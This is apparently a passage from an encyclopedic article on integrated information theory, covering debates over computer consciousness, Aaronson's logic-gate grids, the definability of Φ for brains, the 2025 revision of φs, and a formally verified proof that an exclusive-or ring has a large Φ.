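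*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applied the same reasoning to a basic stored-program computer, extending a 2019 argument by Findlay and others. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will from the same school, summarises their example. A system of four logic gates, PQRS, is a single complex with many distinctions and relations. A computer of 117 gates simulates it exactly, but the computer as a whole has φs = 0. Some of its components, such as the clock and the memory registers, have φs above zero and form small complexes with trivial structures, which would be the same whichever system the computer simulated.

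Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons of a brain, without having the same experience. Their argument covers conventional computers, but not quantum computers or fully neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits are laid out like networks of neurons. If integrated information theory is right, the same program could run on machines with very different values of Φ.

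Shanahan (2015) criticised this position in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, using variations on a familiar thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a person's neurons without changing the person's behaviour. According to IIT, the person's consciousness could fade or vanish while they went on reporting it as before. Defenders of IIT accept that consciousness can change while behaviour stays the same, so the thought experiment shows a counterintuitive consequence of the theory more than an inconsistency in it.

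The 117-gate example does not show that every computer has negligible Φ. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) conclude more narrowly than Zaeemzadeh and Tononi that computers are not conscious by virtue of the functions they perform, and that whether their physical causal structure could make them conscious "remains to be studied". The question is difficult partly because IIT also considers coarser units made up of several smaller ones. A group of gates that behaves like a neuron counts as such a unit only if the group is itself integrated.

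### Grids of logic gates

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that IIT assigns enormous amounts of consciousness to systems that plainly have none. His examples included expander networks, which are hard to divide because any cut into two large parts severs connections in proportion to the network's size. A square grid of N units is easier to divide, since a straight cut through the middle separates only about √N pairs of neighbours. But √N also grows without limit, so a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain.

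Tononi replied that such a grid would be conscious. He compared its experience to staring at a blank wall, and argued that the experience of empty space is richer than it seems and depends on grid-like areas of the cortex. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect high Φ in the posterior cortex partly because of its grid-like connections, so they cannot easily dismiss a grid of gates for having wiring that is too simple.

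Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, offer a different defence. A grid of inactive gates remains in the same state, so the contents of its experience never change. Its uniform structure would correspond to an empty spatial field, with no sense of time. The paper therefore proposes describing consciousness by several quantities, such as average Φ over time, how much the contents vary and how complex they are, and the grid would score highly only on average Φ.

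This defence gives up the claim that Φ alone measures how conscious a system is, the claim that makes upper bounds on Φ interesting for consciousness. Aaronson was also writing about an earlier version of the theory. Mayeux notes that examples like his gave large values for the older measure, but that nobody had shown they would be complexes under the current one.

### Whether a brain has a value of Φ

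Barrett and colleagues also argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. IIT compares descriptions of a system at every grain, with finer or coarser units, time steps and states. For each description, it needs a transition probability matrix (TPM), which gives the probabilities of the next state given only the present one, but many descriptions do not supply these probabilities. For example, if a neuron's state records only whether it is firing now, its next state also depends on when it last fired, because a neuron is less likely to fire again for a few milliseconds after firing. There is then no unique TPM from which to calculate Φ.

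One proposed fix assumes that all past histories are equally likely. Barrett and colleagues reply that the results may not converge as the history gets longer, for instance when a variable follows a random walk. Continuous quantities such as a neuron's voltage are a further problem because IIT averages over all states with equal weight, and no such average exists for a quantity without fixed limits.

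*Intrinsic cause-effect power* gives defenders of IIT a partial answer. It describes a procedure that derives the probabilities for coarser units from a transition probability matrix for the smallest units, so the coarse description need not itself be memoryless. But the procedure requires a discrete, memoryless description at the finest grain, and Barrett and colleagues object that fundamental physics describes continuous fields.

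The objection also applies to using bounds to estimate Φ for brain regions. A formula in N is useful only if one knows what the N units are, and the theory selects them by maximising φs. In a two-unit example in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, a small change in noise determines whether the two units or one coarser unit combining them has the higher φs. Nobody has made such a comparison for cortex. Barrett and colleagues say that researchers have so far calculated Φ only for toy models, and that brain measurements inspired by IIT are proxies, with no known limit on how far they might differ from Φ.

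### The 2025 change to φs

In October 2025, in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, William Mayner, William Marshall and Tononi added to φs the requirement that a system leave itself alternatives. Their example is a unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can set the unit to 0 and then to 1 and see that its state makes a difference. But if the unit is in state 1 and nobody interferes, it can only stay there, so they argue that it makes no difference to itself.

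Let p be the probability that a system goes from its present state into the state it specifies, and let q be the average probability of that next state over all present states. The revised theory uses two quantities:

- **Specification** is p · log₂(p/q), which measures how strongly the system favours the specified state over chance.
- **Differentiation** is −log₂ p, which measures how much room the system leaves for other states.

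The smaller of the two is the intrinsic effect information. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi define intrinsic cause information in a corresponding way, and call the smaller of the cause and effect values the system's intrinsic information, ii. The new definition is

φs = min(φc, φe, ii),

where φc and φe are the cause and effect losses under the minimum partition, as before.

For a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, the chance level is 1/2, so φs is the smaller of p · log₂(2p) and −log₂ p. As p increases from 1/2 to 1, the first rises from zero and the second falls to zero, so φs peaks where they are equal, at p = 0.744, with a value of only 0.427 ibits. Under the 2023 definition, the perfectly reliable unit had the highest value, 1 ibit.

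A fully deterministic system has p = 1, so its φs is now zero. The same is true of every subset of its units, because IIT fixes the outside units in their present states when it calculates a candidate's effects. At the grain of those units, a deterministic network therefore contains no complex with φs above zero. This rules out the deterministic systems with the largest sums of φd in Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's experiments, as well as Aaronson's grid if its gates never fail. Findlay and colleagues' example, PQRS, also has φs = 0 if its four gates are perfectly reliable, the same value as the computer that simulates it.

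The revision also lowers the ceiling on φs, although *Intrinsic cause-effect power* does not derive a new one. The average q includes the present state, which contributes p/2ⁿ for a system of n units, so q is at least p/2ⁿ. Then log₂(p/q) is at most n, and specification is at most p · n. If p is less than 1/n, specification is below 1. If p is at least 1/n, differentiation is at most log₂ n. Since φs cannot exceed either quantity,

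φs ≤ max(1, log₂ n).

For 20 units the limit is about 4.3, compared with 380 under the earlier bound of n(n − 1). For ten billion units it is about 33, compared with about 10²⁰.

Intrinsic information can come fairly close to this limit. Twenty units that each reach their specified state with probability 0.911 have a joint p of about 0.155. If all joint states are equally likely by chance, specification and differentiation are both about 2.69 ibits. φs may be much lower, because it depends on how much information is lost when the system is cut. In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Katsuaki Tanabe proves that a one-way ring of noisy copying units has less than 1 ibit, however many units it contains.

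These low values do not make Φ low, because a complex needs only a higher φs than the systems that overlap it. The 2025 paper changes φs but not φd or φr, so the upper bounds on Φ still hold. But the revision creates a tension, because φd is largest when a mechanism determines its purview with certainty, while φs now depends on the system as a whole leaving its next state partly open. A system can meet both conditions to some extent, since many units can each be quite reliable while their joint state remains uncertain.

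*Intrinsic cause-effect power* describes a six-unit network in which a parameter K controls how deterministic the units are. When K is below about 0.78, noise breaks the network into pairs. Above that value, all six units form a complex, and differentiation begins to limit φs only when K exceeds about 2.84. φs is highest at an intermediate value of K.

### A ring with a provably large Φ

Mayeux proved in 2026 that large complexes with enormous Φ exist under the 2023 definitions, a question that upper bounds and small examples leave open. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument, checked the proof. Mayeux's system is a ring of N units. Each unit takes input from itself and its next two clockwise neighbours, and turns on if an odd number of the three are on (the exclusive-or rule).

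Mayeux's first theorem is that the ring is a complex in every state if N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3. The divisibility condition ensures that each state has exactly one possible predecessor. If N is divisible by 3, the repeating pattern on, on, off has two active units in every group of three, so all units turn off. A ring that is already all off also stays off, so the all-off state has more than one possible predecessor.

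Under the exclusive-or rule, if even one of a unit's three inputs is random, its next state is equally likely to be on or off. When all units are on, the loss from a cut is therefore one ibit for each unit that loses an input, however many inputs that unit loses. Cutting the ring into three arcs of similar length affects at most four units but severs many possible connections. This cut has a lower loss per possible connection than any cut affecting three or fewer units, so the minimum partition affects at least four units and φs is at least 4.

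Once a unit is removed from the ring, any remaining set of k units (k ≥ 2) can be divided into two nearly equal groups by a cut that affects only one unit. This cut severs about k²/4 possible connections. No cut can sever more than k(k − 1), so the set's φs is at most 4k/(k + 1), which is always below 4. The whole ring therefore has a higher φs than any of its parts.

Mayeux's second theorem concerns Φ when all units are on. An arc of L consecutive units contains all the inputs of L − 2 units and determines their next states. A single unit or an adjacent pair determines nothing, because every unit that reads it also has an unknown input. Mayeux proved that every arc of at least three units is a distinction whose cause purview contains the arc itself. At least N²/8 such arcs share each unit in the same state, so the general lower bound for distinctions that share a unit gives

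Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ · 2⁻ᴺ/(2N) − 1.

The factor 2⁻ᴺ/(2N) is a very conservative minimum for an arc's φd divided by the size of its purviews. The resulting lower bound is 2.68 × 10⁷ for 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40 units. The true values are probably much larger. Exact calculations for small rings suggest a bound of about 2^(N²/2)/(2N), which would be roughly 4 × 10⁵⁸ for 20 units.

Even this is tiny compared with Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's ceiling, which for 20 units has more than 315,000 digits. Mayeux originally conjectured that the ring's Φ would also grow double-exponentially, but the ring has too few distinctions. In exhaustive calculations for rings of N = 8, 10, 11 and 13 units, the only distinctions were the whole ring and the arcs of at least three units, for a total of N(N − 3) + 1. For eight units, this is 41 of the 255 possible mechanisms. Mayeux sketches an argument that the same count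 holds for every permitted N, but the Lean proof does not include it.

Each unit in the ring has only three inputs however large N becomes, so a system does not need dense connections to have an enormous Φ. It may not need them for double-exponential growth either. Barrett and colleagues say that in simple grids the sets of units that contribute to Φ are the contiguous ones, and a two-dimensional grid has far more of these than a ring. In a 20 by 20 grid, every other row and one column that joins them form a connected frame. Each of the 190 remaining units touches this frame and can be included or left out, which gives 2¹⁹⁰ contiguous sets that all share the frame. A ring of 400 units has only 158,801 distinctions by Mayeux's count.

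If most of those sets were distinctions with overlapping purviews, the grid's Φ could grow double-exponentially with only a few connections per unit. But a contiguous set is not always a distinction, as the single units and pairs in Mayeux's ring show. Proving that Φ grows this fast would require showing which sets are distinctions under a particular rule, and that the grid is a complex.

Mayeux's ring is deterministic, so under the 2025 definition its φs is zero and it is no longer a complex. A little noise makes it a complex again. Suppose each unit in a ring of 20 takes the wrong value 1% of the time. When all units are on, the loss under the minimum partition is still more than 3 ibits, so differentiation is the smaller term and φs = −20 · log₂ 0.99, or about 0.29. Any smaller set has fewer noisy units and therefore less differentiation, at most 0.28 for 19 units, so its φs is lower than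 the whole ring's. The noisy ring's Φ needs a separate proof because noise also changes φd.
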